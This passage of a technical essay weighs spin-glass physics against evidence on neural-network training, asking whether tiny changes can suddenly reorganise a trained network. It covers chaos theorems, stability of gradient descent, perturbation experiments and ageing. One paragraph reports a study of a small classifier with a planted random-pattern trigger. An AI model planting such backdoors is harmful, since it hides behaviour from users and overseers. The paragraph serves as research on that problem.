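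They also tested the assumption that neurons switch on independently of the input. If it were true, all neurons would be active for about the same share of inputs, and all inputs would activate about the same share of neurons. They measured both shares in five-layer networks, before training and after training to at least 97% accuracy on MNIST, using real digits and 10,000 random vectors. In ReLU networks, the share of active neurons usually varied little from input to input. But some neurons were active for far more inputs than others, except in an untrained, fully connected network that received random vectors. The assumption is therefore most plausible before training, but the band of low critical points is supposed to describe where training ends.

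The Hessians of real networks are another problem. Experiments that Baskerville and colleagues cite found several very large eigenvalues and a great many near zero, quite unlike a semicircle. In his later thesis, Baskerville found that the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues do agree statistically with those of random matrices. But very different kinds of random matrix share these statistics, a property called universality, so the agreement is not evidence for a spin glass in particular.

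Residual networks have shortcuts around their layers, so their paths differ in length. Littwin and Wolf therefore obtained a mixture of energies with different values of $p$. In a very deep network, nearly all of this mixture comes from paths whose length is close to $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the full depth, where $\beta$ is proportional to the overall size of the weights. With a common choice of starting weights, $\beta$ equals the probability that a ReLU is active. If that probability is one half, the dominant paths are about a third of the full depth. As the weights grow during training, longer paths dominate. The most suitable spin-glass model therefore changes during training, but it changes smoothly with the size of the weights.

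Even if a real network matched a spin glass perfectly, the theorems would describe only its loss landscape. They count critical points and give their heights, but include no learning rate or training steps, so they do not imply that weights or decisions ever change suddenly. Baskerville and colleagues doubt that the average properties of such landscapes matter to gradient-based training that runs for a realistic time, and they cite work comparing the dynamics of networks and glasses as part of the evidence for their doubt.

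### A glass of neurons that training destroys

The other translation fits an untrained network much better. Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, replaced each neuron with an up-or-down spin and used the weights as couplings. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers, as in the SK model, except that they connect only neighbouring layers. The researchers showed analytically that this layered model has a spin-glass phase at low temperature. If all layers have the same size and there are $L$ sets of weights between them, the glass melts at

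$$T_c = \sqrt{2C\cos\left(\frac{\pi}{L+2}\right)}$$

where $C/n$ is the variance of the weights in layers of $n$ neurons. For $C=1$, the melting temperature is 1 with two layers of spins and approaches 1.41 in a very deep network, where almost every spin interacts with a layer on each side.

Once training starts, the weights are no longer independent, so this formula does not apply. Barney and colleagues therefore used the Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations, which relate each spin's average value to the averages of the spins coupled to it and can be applied to a single set of couplings. Above the melting temperature, the only solution has every average equal to zero. Other solutions appear at the melting temperature, and their number depends on the kind of order that is forming. A glass has many solutions, and their number grows in proportion to the size of the system. An ordinary ferromagnet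 has two, which differ only in that every spin is reversed.

The researchers trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST. Some had ordinary ReLUs, while others had neurons restricted to +1 and −1, which match the spins more closely:

| Type of neuron | Learning rate | Epochs | Final validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.0001 | 500 | 2.7% |
| ±1 | 0.000001 | 960 | 7.4% |
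| ReLU | 0.0001 | 60 | 1.9% |
| ReLU | 0.000001 | 960 | 2.7% |

In both types, training quickly replaced the spin-glass phase with another. Before training, the relevant eigenvalues were closely packed and became unstable together, so many solutions appeared at once. After training, a few eigenvalues had separated from the rest, and the first to become unstable did so alone, so there was only one solution and its mirror image at the melting temperature. Barney and colleagues call this "hidden order" because training determines the pattern in which the spins align.

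The melting temperature then grew as a power of training time, $T_c\propto t^{\alpha}$, so each doubling of the training time multiplied it by the same factor, $2^\alpha$. The exponent depended on how fast the network was learning. At the higher learning rate, the exponent fell at around the time the validation error levelled off. The researchers interpret this as the point when the network had learned most of what generalises.

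Growth of this kind is gradual, but the loss of the spin-glass phase looked abrupt. At the higher learning rate, the gap between the first eigenvalue and its neighbour jumped within the first few epochs, too fast for the researchers to determine the nature of the change. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, the melting temperature stayed roughly constant for several epochs before it began to rise, and the gap jumped at about the same time. Each epoch had 1,875 updates (60,000 images in batches of 32), so the jump came after thousands of updates. The researchers analysed the network only once per epoch, so their curves could not show a jump within a single update.

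It is also unclear how much the spin system reveals about the network, because the network's output does not come from spins settling at some temperature. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network without biases doubles the melting temperature without changing any of the network's classifications. Larger weights do not fully explain the rise in melting temperature, however, because most eigenvalues of the coupling matrix kept their original distribution while a few grew. Barney and colleagues speculate that the hidden order encodes the task. If so, it must include more than the dominant pattern, because a single pattern and its mirror image cannot distinguish ten digits.

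Their analysis also holds only near the melting temperature. More solutions could appear at lower temperatures, so a trained network's spin system might still be glassy there.

### Overlaps in a single trained network

Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, does examine lower temperatures. He too gives each neuron a spin and makes every connection work in both directions. He then simulates 1,000 copies of this system at each temperature and calculates the overlap of every pair. The average absolute overlap at each temperature forms a curve that describes one particular network rather than a statistical ensemble. His basic test uses a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Unrelated configurations of its 768 spins would have an average absolute overlap of about 0.03.

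At high temperature, trained and untrained networks gave similar curves. Below a temperature of about 2.5, the curves separated, and the trained network had much greater overlaps. The difference was consistent across ten networks trained on the same task, and Li also found it in small networks attached to an image classifier and to a text generator trained on Shakespeare.

Li attributes the high overlaps to metastable states that appear as the network fits its data, and he connects them with the way a spin glass breaks up into many states. But an average overlap cannot establish this. When signs are ignored, the average is high if all copies end up in one ordered state or its mirror image, and lower if there are many unrelated states, because copies often end up in different ones. Li's results are therefore at least as compatible with the hidden order of Barney and colleagues as with a glass.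 Deciding between them would require the full distribution of overlaps, but Li used only the average. He also did not measure how long the spins take to relax, and the 200 rounds of updates that began every simulation may be too few for a glassy system to reach equilibrium.

In his basic test, the overlaps started to rise only after the loss and accuracy had levelled off. At steps 792 and 3,168, the training loss was about 0.00015 and test accuracy was above 99.9%, but the overlap curves were clearly different. The spin system had changed considerably while the network's decisions on the test images had hardly changed, which bears directly on the premise that a reorganised state makes different decisions.

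In another experiment, Li prepared a network to give a fixed response to a particular random pattern, then rescaled its weights so that their distribution looked like that of a normal random start. He trained one copy with a learning rate of 0.001 and another with 0.00001. Both reached similar accuracy on ordinary images, but their overlap curves differed, and the copy trained at the lower rate was much easier to disrupt with the planted pattern. The network did not become more vulnerable when he planted a red square in the images themselves instead of a pattern in the features that the network received.

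The curves are also sensitive to details of the set-up. When Li gave the digit classifiers 32 input features instead of 10, most networks trained on three or more digits had lower overlaps and looked more like untrained ones. He tested only plain layered networks of a few hundred neurons, and simulating the spins of a large model would take too much computation to be practical.

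## Do tiny changes overturn a spin glass, and does gradient descent inherit that sensitivity?

Even if networks resemble spin glasses, Gwern's argument works only if tiny changes really overturn a spin glass and gradient descent is sensitive in the same way. Tiny changes do overturn very large spin glasses in equilibrium, but they usually have little effect in small samples and laboratory magnets. Short runs of gradient descent don't have this sensitivity. In long runs, a tiny change can lead to a completely different end state, but training can reach that state without a sudden step.

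### How to measure chaos

To test for disorder chaos, physicists change every coupling slightly and compare the equilibrium states before and after. Krząkała and Bouchaud, in *Disorder chaos in spin glasses*, used the rule

$$J_{ij}' = \frac{J_{ij}+x_{ij}\,\Delta J}{\sqrt{1+\Delta J^2}}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is a new random number for each coupling, with a typical size of 1, and $\Delta J$ sets the strength of the change. At $\Delta J=0.01$, each coupling changes by around 1% of the couplings' typical size. The denominator keeps that typical size constant, so the new magnet is statistically just like the old one.

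We can compare the two magnets by drawing one configuration from the equilibrium of each and computing their overlap. In a system with disorder chaos, the overlap goes to zero as the number of spins grows, however small $\Delta J$ is. Temperature chaos is defined the same way, except that the couplings stay fixed and the two temperatures differ slightly. In both cases, the size of the change stays fixed as the system grows. In any finite magnet, a small enough change has almost no effect, so the claim that the slightest change reorganises everything is about infinitely large systems.

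Two copies of a magnet with identical couplings already differ somewhat because heat disturbs them. Katzgraber and Krząkała, in *Temperature and Disorder Chaos in three-dimensional Ising Spin Glasses*, corrected for this by taking the average squared overlap of a pair in which one copy was changed and dividing it by that of an unchanged pair. A ratio of 1 means the change had no effect, and a ratio near 0 means the two states have nothing in common. Squaring removes the overlap's sign, which carries no information because reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged.

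El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke (2023) point out a subtler problem with overlaps in *Sampling from Mean-Field Gibbs Measures via Diffusion Processes*. At infinite temperature every configuration is equally likely, so two random draws have an overlap near zero whatever the couplings are. The overlap test counts this as disorder chaos, even though changing the couplings has not changed the distribution. They therefore compare the two distributions directly, using the transport distance. This pairs each draw from the old equilibrium with a draw from the new one, making the pairs as similar as possible, and measures the typical difference that remains within them. For up-or-down spins, the square of the distance is four times the share of spins that differ within the pairs. At infinite temperature the distance is zero, because the two distributions are identical and each draw can be paired with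 itself.

By this stricter test, the models are chaotic only at low temperature. For models whose energy contains only products of even numbers of spins, including the SK model, El Alaoui and colleagues proved that the transport distance stays above some positive value below the critical temperature, no matter how small the change in the couplings. They also proved that, at sufficiently high temperature, the distance shrinks to zero along with the change.

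### Two valleys of nearly equal depth

A large spin glass is this fragile because very different configurations have nearly the same energy. In their survey *Optimization of random high-dimensional functions*, Auffinger, Montanari and Subag (2022) describe nearly optimal configurations that are almost perpendicular to each other, so their overlap is close to zero. In the spherical $p$-spin model with $p\geq3$, barriers whose height grows in proportion to $N$ separate the deepest valleys.

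Suppose a 3-spin model has a million spins, in units where its lowest energy is about −1.66 million. Its two deepest valleys, A and B, are perpendicular, A is deeper by 1, and any path between them climbs by at least 20,000. Changing the couplings with $\Delta J=0.001$ changes the energy of any particular configuration by a random amount of about $0.001\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=1$. The difference between A and B therefore changes by about 1.4, which gives B roughly a one in four chance of becoming the deeper valley. If it does, the new lowest-energy configuration has nothing in common with the old one.

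But the barrier between the valleys hardly changes. The new couplings shift the energy of a configuration by at most about 0.001 × 1.66 million = 1,660, so the climb out of A is still at least 16,680. A system that was in A before the change stays there, and the bottom of its valley moves only slightly. It could reach B, which now has the lower energy, only if the search were restarted or an extremely improbable fluctuation carried it over the barrier.

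The same reasoning explains why larger systems are more sensitive. Krząkała and Bouchaud considered the configurations that one gets from the optimum by flipping a connected cluster of spins. Inside the cluster both spins of every pair flip, so their coupling contributes the same energy as before. Only the couplings across the cluster's surface matter. In a three-dimensional magnet, flipping a cluster of diameter $\ell$ typically costs an energy proportional to $\ell^{\theta}$, with $\theta\approx0.2$. The surface crosses about $\ell^{d_s}$ couplings, with $d_s\approx2.6$, and their random changes partly cancel, which leaves a total of around $\Delta J\,\ell^{d_s/2}$. This total grows faster with $\ell$ than the cost does. The two are equal at

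$$\ell_c \approx \Delta J^{-1/\zeta}, \qquad \zeta=\frac{d_s}{2}-\theta\approx1.1$$

Clusters larger than this length generally flip, while the old order survives at shorter distances. Up to a constant factor, a 10% change reorganises the magnet on scales above 8 atomic spacings, and a 1% change does so above 66. In models without distances, such as the SK model, the effect depends on $\Delta J\sqrt N$, so a system with a hundred times as many spins needs a change only a tenth as large for the same effect.

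### Evidence from simulations and a real magnet

Krząkała and Bouchaud tested this by computing the lowest-energy states of about 2,000 samples before and after changes of various sizes. They used square lattices of up to 60 × 60 spins, cubic lattices of up to 10 × 10 × 10, and random networks of up to 448 spins. All three followed the predicted scaling, although the best fit for the cubic lattices had an exponent of about 1.3 instead of 1.1.

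In samples smaller than $\ell_c$, they found that a small change flips many spins in a few samples rather than a few spins in every sample. Most samples did not change at all, and the share that did was proportional to $\Delta J$. Among samples with an overlap of 0.9 or less, the average overlap was about 0.57 however small the change, which corresponds to flipping around a fifth of the spins. Even these samples kept much of their old state, so small systems do not reorganise completely.

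Katzgraber and Krząkała simulated disorder chaos and temperature chaos in cubic lattices of up to 1,000 spins, at about a fifth of the freezing temperature. They averaged over 2,500 samples of the largest lattice and 10,000 of the smallest ones. After rescaling, the two kinds of chaos followed nearly the same curve at low temperature, but temperature chaos set in at lengths about 8.7 times as great. A cube 8.7 times as wide contains about 660 times as many spins, which explains why earlier simulations had found disorder chaos but not temperature chaos. A small change in temperature had a large effect on a few samples and hardly any on the rest.

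In real magnets, experimenters can change the temperature but not the individual couplings. In *Nature of Temperature Chaos in Spin Glasses*, Li, He and Orbach (2025) used a crystal of copper with 6% manganese, which freezes at 31.5 K. They cooled it to 18 K, left it there for 10,000 seconds, lowered the temperature a little and waited another 10,000 seconds. They then switched on a weak magnetic field. The magnetisation of an older spin glass responds more slowly, so the time at which it rises fastest indicates the sample's effective age. The sample should seem older than one they cooled directly to the final temperature if the order that formed at 18 K survived the cooling, and equally old if the cooling erased it.

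| Drop from 18 K | Effective age if nothing is lost (calculated) | Effective age measured | Effective age after direct cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 K | 41,000 s | 39,200 s | 18,500 s |
| 0.10 K | 46,700 s | 43,800 s | 19,000 s |
| 0.30 K | 83,100 s | 61,600 s | 19,100 s |
| 1.00 K | 1,420,000 s | 106,800 s | 18,400 s |
| 2.50 K | 2.7 billion s | 19,000 s | 19,000 s |

After the smallest drop, the measured age differed by only about 4% from the value for a sample that had lost nothing. The gap grew rapidly with larger drops, and after a drop of 2.5 K the sample behaved as if it had never been at 18 K. Li and colleagues conclude that temperature chaos is always present but small for small changes. The evidence for small drops is delicate, because they calculated the age of a sample that loses nothing from measurements on a different alloy. An error of a few per cent in this calculation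 could hide the effect or create a false one.

The correlated regions in the crystal were less than ten times as wide as the typical distance between manganese atoms. This may be why the change was so gradual, since the argument about clusters implies that a small region rarely reorganises after a small change. Equilibrium in an infinite spin glass is as fragile as Gwern suggested, but a real spin glass stays almost the same when it cools by 0.3%.

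### Avalanches

A spin glass itself, and not only its equilibrium, can change abruptly when an external magnetic field is slowly increased at zero temperature. Each spin stays as it is until the total influence on it, from the field and the other spins, changes sign, and then it flips. Its flip changes the influence on every spin coupled to it, which may make some of those flip too. This cascade is called an avalanche, and it can be large even if the increase in the field that triggered it was tiny.

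In 1999 Ferenc Pázmándi, Gergely Zaránd and Gergely Zimányi simulated this process in the SK model. They found avalanches of all sizes, up to a limit that grew with the system, and they didn't have to tune the field or the couplings to produce them. A rough count explains why. When one spin flips, it changes the influence on each other spin by about $2/\sqrt N$. Only spins that are this close to flipping are in danger. In the SK model's stable states, the density of spins near the flipping point falls to zero in proportion to the distance from it. The number in danger is therefore roughly

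$$N\int_0^{2/\sqrt N} c\,h\,dh = 2c$$

where $c$ is a constant, so it does not depend on $N$. Each flip endangers about one other spin, whether the system has a thousand spins or a million. This puts the system on the border between cascades that die out at once and cascades that keep growing.

Avalanches are better support for Gwern's view than disorder chaos, because they happen to the system's actual state. But they depend on spins that flip all the way as soon as they cross a threshold, and weights in gradient descent have no such threshold. The closest equivalent would be to train a network until its loss stops falling, change the data slightly, continue training until the loss stops falling again, and record how far the weights have moved. If networks have avalanches, many repetitions would give mostly small movements and a few very large ones, and the largest would grow with the size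 of the network. The best-known perturbation experiments on networks compare the ends of two training runs, so they do not measure this. Even if retraining did produce a large movement, it could be spread over thousands of updates, because the weights would still have to descend step by step into their new valley.

### Short runs of gradient descent are not chaotic

To see whether gradient descent inherits disorder chaos, we can start two runs from the same point with slightly different couplings and ask how far apart they end. Huang and Sellke (2021) proved in *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Optimizing Mean Field Spin Glasses* that if the number of steps does not grow with the system size $N$, the final distance is at most a constant times the change in the couplings (a Lipschitz bound). The constant does not depend on $N$, and the bound holds for all couplings except a set whose probability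 shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows.

The core of the proof is short. Let $\delta$ be the size of the change in the couplings and $D_t$ the distance between the two runs after $t$ steps, both scaled so that they do not grow automatically with $N$. The slopes that the two runs follow differ for two reasons. The couplings are different, which contributes at most $C\delta$ for some constant $C$, and the runs are at different points, which contributes at most $CD_t$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, one step therefore gives

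$$D_{t+1}\le D_t+\eta C\,(D_t+\delta)$$

Since the runs start together, it follows that after $T$ steps

$$D_T\le\delta\left[(1+\eta C)^T-1\right]$$

If $\eta C=0.1$, the distance after 10 gradient descent steps is at most 1.6 times the change in the couplings. So a change of one in a million has an effect of at most 1.6 in a million, even if the same change makes the lowest-energy state completely different.

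Huang and Sellke proved the same for Langevin dynamics run for a fixed time, with a boundary that keeps the configuration from escaping to infinity. Both runs receive the same random noise, so it cancels in the difference between them, which obeys a similar inequality.

This stability also limits what the algorithms can do, and the paper's main purpose was to explain why. In many spin glasses, algorithms that depend smoothly on the couplings cannot get close to the lowest energy. For the spherical $p$-spin model with even $p\geq4$, the lowest energy they can reach is the threshold at which Choromanska and colleagues expected descent in a deep network to end. To prove this, Huang and Sellke imagined running an algorithm on many magnets whose couplings are related like members of a family tree, so that close relatives have similar couplings. A smooth algorithm's outputs would have to branch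 in the same way, with every degree of similarity between them. But below the threshold energy, no sufficiently rich tree of this kind exists.

### Why a stable algorithm misses equilibrium

El Alaoui and colleagues used disorder chaos directly to prove a similar result about reaching equilibrium. They call an algorithm stable if a vanishingly small change in the couplings has a vanishingly small effect on the distribution of its outputs, measured by the transport distance. Suppose that such an algorithm could produce samples from equilibrium. Then, by the triangle inequality,

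$$W(\mu,\mu')\le W(\mu,A)+W(A,A')+W(A',\mu')$$

where $W$ is the transport distance, $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the old and new equilibria, and $A$ and $A'$ are the algorithm's output distributions. At low temperature the left-hand side stays above some positive number, however small the change. Stability makes the middle term on the right as small as one likes. The algorithm must therefore be wrong by a fixed amount for at least one of the two magnets. Since these are statistically alike, it is wrong on average for both.

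In some models the failure begins above the critical temperature. With up-or-down spins and large even $p$, equilibrium is chaotic even in a range of higher temperatures, where the probability is split among exponentially many separate clusters. The critical temperature of these models is about 0.85, and El Alaoui and colleagues' theorem covers temperatures up to 1.20. The SK model has no such range. Michael Celentano later proved that El Alaoui and colleagues' stable algorithm works for the SK model at every temperature above the critical one.

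So the third premise of the spin-glass argument, that both the path and the equilibrium are sensitive to tiny changes, is false for short runs on these models. Because short gradient descent is not chaotic, it cannot reach the chaotic equilibrium.

### How far the theorems reach

The most important restriction is the running time. In the example with $\eta C=0.1$, the bound after 100 steps is about 14,000 times the change in the couplings, and after 1,000 steps it is more than $10^{41}$ times that change. By then the bound is useless, because two points on a sphere can't be further apart than its diameter. The theorem therefore can't rule out that long runs diverge, but it doesn't show that they do.

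Some long runs of gradient descent do inherit this sensitivity. In *Polynomial-time sampling despite disorder chaos*, Ma and Schramm (2025) point out that gradient descent stops being smooth once the number of steps grows with the size of the system. Their example is the search for the top eigenvector of a random matrix, which is the same problem as finding the lowest energy of the spherical model with $p=2$. That model has only two minima, so sensitivity to the couplings doesn't require many minima.

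A simplified version with two directions shows what happens during such a run. Suppose that, with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies a configuration's component along the first direction by 1.1 and its component along the second by 1.099, before rescaling to the original length. A small change in the couplings swaps these two factors. Let the original run and the changed run both start exactly halfway between the two directions:

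| Steps | Angle between the two runs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5° |
| 5,000 | 89° |

After 5,000 steps the runs are almost perpendicular, with an overlap near zero, yet neither ever turns by more than 0.03° in a single step. Comparing two whole runs therefore does not show how suddenly either one changed. Huang and Sellke's theorem concerns the end points of two runs, so it does not limit the size of an update.

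Ma and Schramm's main result is another case in which a simple process inherits disorder chaos. They studied how to draw a random independent set, which is a set of points with no connections between them, from a graph in which each pair of $n$ points is connected with probability one half. If one redraws a small fixed share of the connections, the old and new distributions of independent sets become as different as they can be when $n$ is large enough. Nevertheless, a simple procedure produces nearly correct samples in a number of steps proportional to $n$. It starts with the empty set, then repeatedly picks a random point and tosses a coin to decide whether to add it (if it has no connections to points in the set) or remove it.

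A procedure that was stable in El Alaoui and colleagues' sense would fail, so this one's output must change drastically when the graph changes slightly. But each step adds or removes at most one point, so the difference again builds up gradually. Ma and Schramm conclude that disorder chaos does not prove that a sampling problem is hard, and they advise caution about lower bounds that cover only a fixed number of gradient steps. However, they do not expect longer runs to solve the hard cases of the $p$-spin model.

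The proof of their chaos theorem works because only a small part of an old independent set remains independent after the change. If one redraws 2% of the connections, this argument doesn't apply until the sets contain well over a thousand points. A typical independent set has about $\log_2 n$ points, or 20 in a graph with a million, so $n$ would have to exceed $2^{1000}$. Disorder chaos in the limit of infinite size can therefore be irrelevant for graphs of any size that exists in practice.

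All these theorems are also about random problems. Huang and Sellke's couplings are independent normal random numbers, whereas the images or sentences in a training set have a lot in common. But the inequality for a single step does not depend on this randomness. It holds for any loss whose slope changes at a limited rate, as long as the runs stay in a region where that limit applies. The slope of a ReLU network's loss can jump at the kinks, so the argument would need extending to cover these networks.

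Finally, Huang and Sellke mention in a footnote that some of the algorithms they cover finish by rounding each number to +1 or −1, which makes the output discontinuous. If a number ends at 0.001 in one run and −0.001 in another, rounding turns a difference of 0.002 into a difference of 2, the largest possible. Without the rounding, the algorithms perform equally well and are smooth. A network that gives only its most probable answer rounds in a similar way.

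### Perturbing real training runs

The theorems don't settle what happens in long training runs, so the question has to be tested by experiment for real networks. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues did this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They trained an image classifier for a while, made two copies, and continued training each copy with the examples in a different random order. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two copies' final weights. If the error rises along the line, there is a barrier between the copies, which suggests that they ended in different valleys.

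Copies of two standard networks for small colour photographs, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, ended with a barrier between them if they separated at the very start of training. The barrier disappeared if the copies of a network separated later, after about 3% of the training run for ResNet-20 and about 1.5% for VGG-16. From then on, the random order of the examples no longer affected which valley the network ended in. A smaller network for handwritten digits had no barrier even when its copies separated at the start.

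These copies received different examples at every step after they separated, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of one tiny change. Gül Sena Altıntaş and colleagues isolated it in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) by altering a network's weights very slightly at a chosen moment and otherwise keeping the two training runs identical. Early in training, even extremely small changes reliably made the runs diverge, but the effect weakened rapidly as training went on. The researchers measured the distance and the barrier between the two runs' final weights, then repeated the measurements after matching up the hidden neurons, whose order is arbitrary. They also compared the networks' internal activity.

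Early training is therefore sensitive in the way that weather is, perhaps partly because training amplifies small asymmetries while the loss is still on a plateau. These differences can grow without any single step being sudden. In these experiments, a tiny change mattered much less at the end of training than at the beginning, as one would expect from the two valleys of a spin glass, where a system that has settled into one valley stays there. If real training inherited the chaos of equilibrium, the change should have mattered at least as much at the end, when the network is closest to fitting its data.

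## Does training slow down like a glass?

A system that has settled into one valley stays there, but a large spin glass can take longer to settle than anyone can wait. After sudden cooling, it loses energy more and more slowly and approaches a level above its lowest energy. If training works the same way, a network should change more and more slowly as it learns. Researchers have tested this by measuring networks in the same way as glasses. Networks that are too small to fit their training data behave much like a glass. Larger ones slow down for a similar reason but do not get stuck.

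### Cooling a spin glass suddenly

In 1993 Cugliandolo and Kurchan, in *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*, worked out how the spherical $p$-spin model evolves under Langevin dynamics at a low temperature when it starts in a random configuration, as if at infinite temperature. They assumed infinitely many spins, so their results hold for times that are long but do not grow with the size of the system.

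The energy falls as a power of time, so each halving of its excess above the limiting value takes longer than the one before. If the excess is proportional to $1/t$, for example, it halves between times 100 and 200, then takes until time 400 to halve again. Under exponential decay, every halving would take the same time. At zero temperature, the energy approaches the threshold energy rather than the lowest energy. Above the threshold, nearly all critical points are saddles.

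One can see how the motion slows by comparing two snapshots of the same system:

$$\Delta(t_w,t_w+t)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s_i(t_w+t)-s_i(t_w)\big)^2$$

This is the two-time mean-square displacement, $\Delta$. The waiting time, $t_w$, is the system's age at the first snapshot, and $t$ is the time between the snapshots. On the sphere, $\Delta = 2(1-C)$, where $C$ is the overlap of the two snapshots, so $\Delta$ is 0 if nothing has moved and 2 if the snapshots are unrelated.

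To check for ageing, physicists plot $\Delta$ against $t$ for several waiting times $t_w$. In equilibrium the curves coincide, because the system's age makes no difference. If the system ages, each increase in $t_w$ shifts the curve to the right, since an older system needs longer to move the same distance.

In the $p$-spin model, the overlap first drops quickly to a value $q$ and then falls as

$$C=q\left(\frac{t_w}{t_w+t}\right)^{\nu}$$

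with $\nu$ between 0 and 1. Only the ratio of the two ages matters. If a glass of age 1,000 takes another 1,000 units of time to lose a certain amount of overlap, a glass of age 10,000 takes another 10,000. On the plot, the quick drop appears as a rise to a plateau, where the spins rattle about without getting anywhere. For $p=3$ at a temperature of 0.5, Cugliandolo and Kurchan's formulas give $q\approx0.64$, which puts the plateau at $\Delta\approx0.72$. An older system stays on the plateau longer but always leaves it eventually.

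### Fewer and fewer ways down

*Phase space geometry and slow dynamics* (Kurchan and Laloux, 1996) describes a mechanism for this slowness that works even at zero temperature, where there are no fluctuations, and "does not involve any sudden processes of barrier jumping". If barriers caused the slowness, as one might expect, the system would instead rest in a valley for a long time, then leap out when a rare fluctuation carried it over the edge.

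The mechanism depends on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The outermost 1% of a ball's radius contains 3% of its volume in three dimensions, 63% in 100 dimensions and 99.996% in 1,000. Each minimum has a basin, the set of starting points from which descent leads to it. Nearly all of a basin's volume likewise lies next to its border, so a random starting point is almost on a border. Descent from a point exactly on the border would lead to a saddle instead of a minimum, and descent from a point just beside it lingers near that saddle. The border is itself divided into basins, whose borders lead to saddles with two downhill directions, and so on. The system thus passes saddles with fewer and fewer downhill directions, and it slows down because it has fewer ways to lose energy.

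Kurchan and Laloux illustrated this with the spherical model for $p=2$, which they could solve exactly. It has only two minima, so there are no valleys to trap it. At zero temperature, its energy per spin at time $t$ is $3/(8t)$ above the minimum, and the share of directions that lead downhill shrinks like $t^{-3/2}$. From their solution one can also calculate the displacement:

$$\Delta=2\left[1-\left(\frac{4t_w(t_w+t)}{(2t_w+t)^2}\right)^{3/4}\right]$$

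These formulas give the following values for a billion spins, where one unit of time corresponds to $1/\eta$ steps of gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$.

| Age | Energy per spin above the minimum | Downhill directions | Displacement over the next 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00375 | 138,000 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.000375 | 4,400 | 0.0034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000375 | 140 | 0.000037 |

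So a system can age without having any traps. Where it will end up can also stay undetermined for a very long time. In this model, the sign of one component determines which of the two minima the system approaches. At any fixed time, that component is so small that a little thermal noise can flip its sign, so two copies of the system can end up in opposite minima.

For $p\geq3$, exponentially many minima lie below the threshold, but the dynamics doesn't reach them. Huang and Sellke (2025), in *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses*, proved this for Langevin dynamics on spherical spin glasses without an external field. They defined a well as a point where the slope is almost zero and the energy curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in nearly every direction. After any fixed time, the probability that the system is in a well shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows.

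A pure glass, whose random couplings contain no rule to discover, changes slowly, without sudden jumps. If a network in training were such a glass, sudden shifts in its behaviour would be less likely. In models with a hidden rule, however, a stall can end suddenly.

### The same measurements on image classifiers

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues applied these measurements to four networks. The first had a single hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, and the second had three small fully connected layers. The third was a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, and the fourth was an 18-layer residual network. The researchers trained the networks on handwritten digits and on two collections of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They kept the learning rate constant and usually continued training long after the network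 classified every training image correctly.

Training went through three stages. At first the loss hardly changed. It then fell by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in the number of updates. If this stage lasts from update 1,000 to update 100,000, the first half of the improvement takes about 9,000 updates and the second half takes about 90,000. In the last stage the loss was close to zero and fell much more slowly.

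The displacement of the weights showed the same stages. In the first, the curves for different waiting times coincided. In the second, they shifted to the right as the waiting time increased, as in a glass. In the third, the weights wandered at a rate that depended on the noise in SGD, and the waiting time no longer mattered. The last stage was less clear for the residual network because the researchers could not train it long enough.

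The descent thus resembles that of the $p$-spin model but ends differently. The networks reached the bottom of the landscape, while a $p$-spin model with as many variables would take exponentially long to get below the threshold. Ageing also stopped in the networks, whereas it continues in the glass even as the energy approaches its final value. The networks' curves also lacked the plateau that appears when a glass moves around within one small region.

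Baity-Jesi and colleagues found no sign that the networks crossed barriers, though their evidence is indirect. Crossing high barriers would have taken far longer than the training runs did. The network with 10,000 hidden neurons also aged like the others, although theory suggests that such a network has no barriers if it is wide enough. They attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions, along which the loss hardly changes.

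These curves would show a wholesale reorganisation of the weights but could easily miss a small one, because the displacement is an average over all weights. If 60 of the convolutional network's 60,000 weights suddenly moved by 0.1, the displacement would rise by only 0.00001. For two of the networks, the researchers also averaged over several runs, which would blur jumps that happened at different times.

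### Networks that are too small for their data

The result changed when Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut the single hidden layer from 10,000 neurons to 10. The smaller network was under-parameterised, with too few weights to fit every example. On CIFAR-10 its loss levelled off well above zero. Its displacement curves coincided at short times and then separated according to age, as they do in the 3-spin model. The researchers conjectured from this test that a phase transition separates an easy regime, in which large networks learn without getting trapped, from a hard, glassy one.

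Herrera Segura, Montoya and Tapias (2022), in *Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks*, also found ageing in such networks, but it was weaker than in the $p$-spin model. The time the weights took to move a given distance grew as a power of the waiting time, with an exponent below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, for instance, the weights of a network 100 times as old would take only 10 times as long to move the same distance. For their classification problem, the exponent was the same in different architectures with equal numbers of weights.

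The boundary between the two regimes resembles jamming, where loose particles become a solid as their density increases. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2018) compares fully connected networks with ellipses that repel each other. At low density, all the ellipses fit without touching, and the energy is zero. Above a critical density, some have to overlap, which makes the energy positive.

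In a network, an example that the weights fail to fit plays the part of an overlap. The comparison is closest for a loss such as

$$\ell=\tfrac12\max(0,\,1-yf)^2$$

where $y=\pm1$ is the correct answer and $f$ is the network's output. An example costs nothing once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1, just as two particles have no energy once they are far enough apart. Adding examples without adding weights is like increasing the density.

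Geiger and colleagues also drew on the analogy to argue that learning near the transition is prone to avalanches, which are abrupt changes in the set of examples that the network has learned. They inferred this from the curvature of the loss, which near the transition behaves as it does in jammed solids. Their suggestion supports Gwern's expectation better than anything in the $p$-spin model does, but it applies only near the transition, and an avalanche in this sense could still take many updates.

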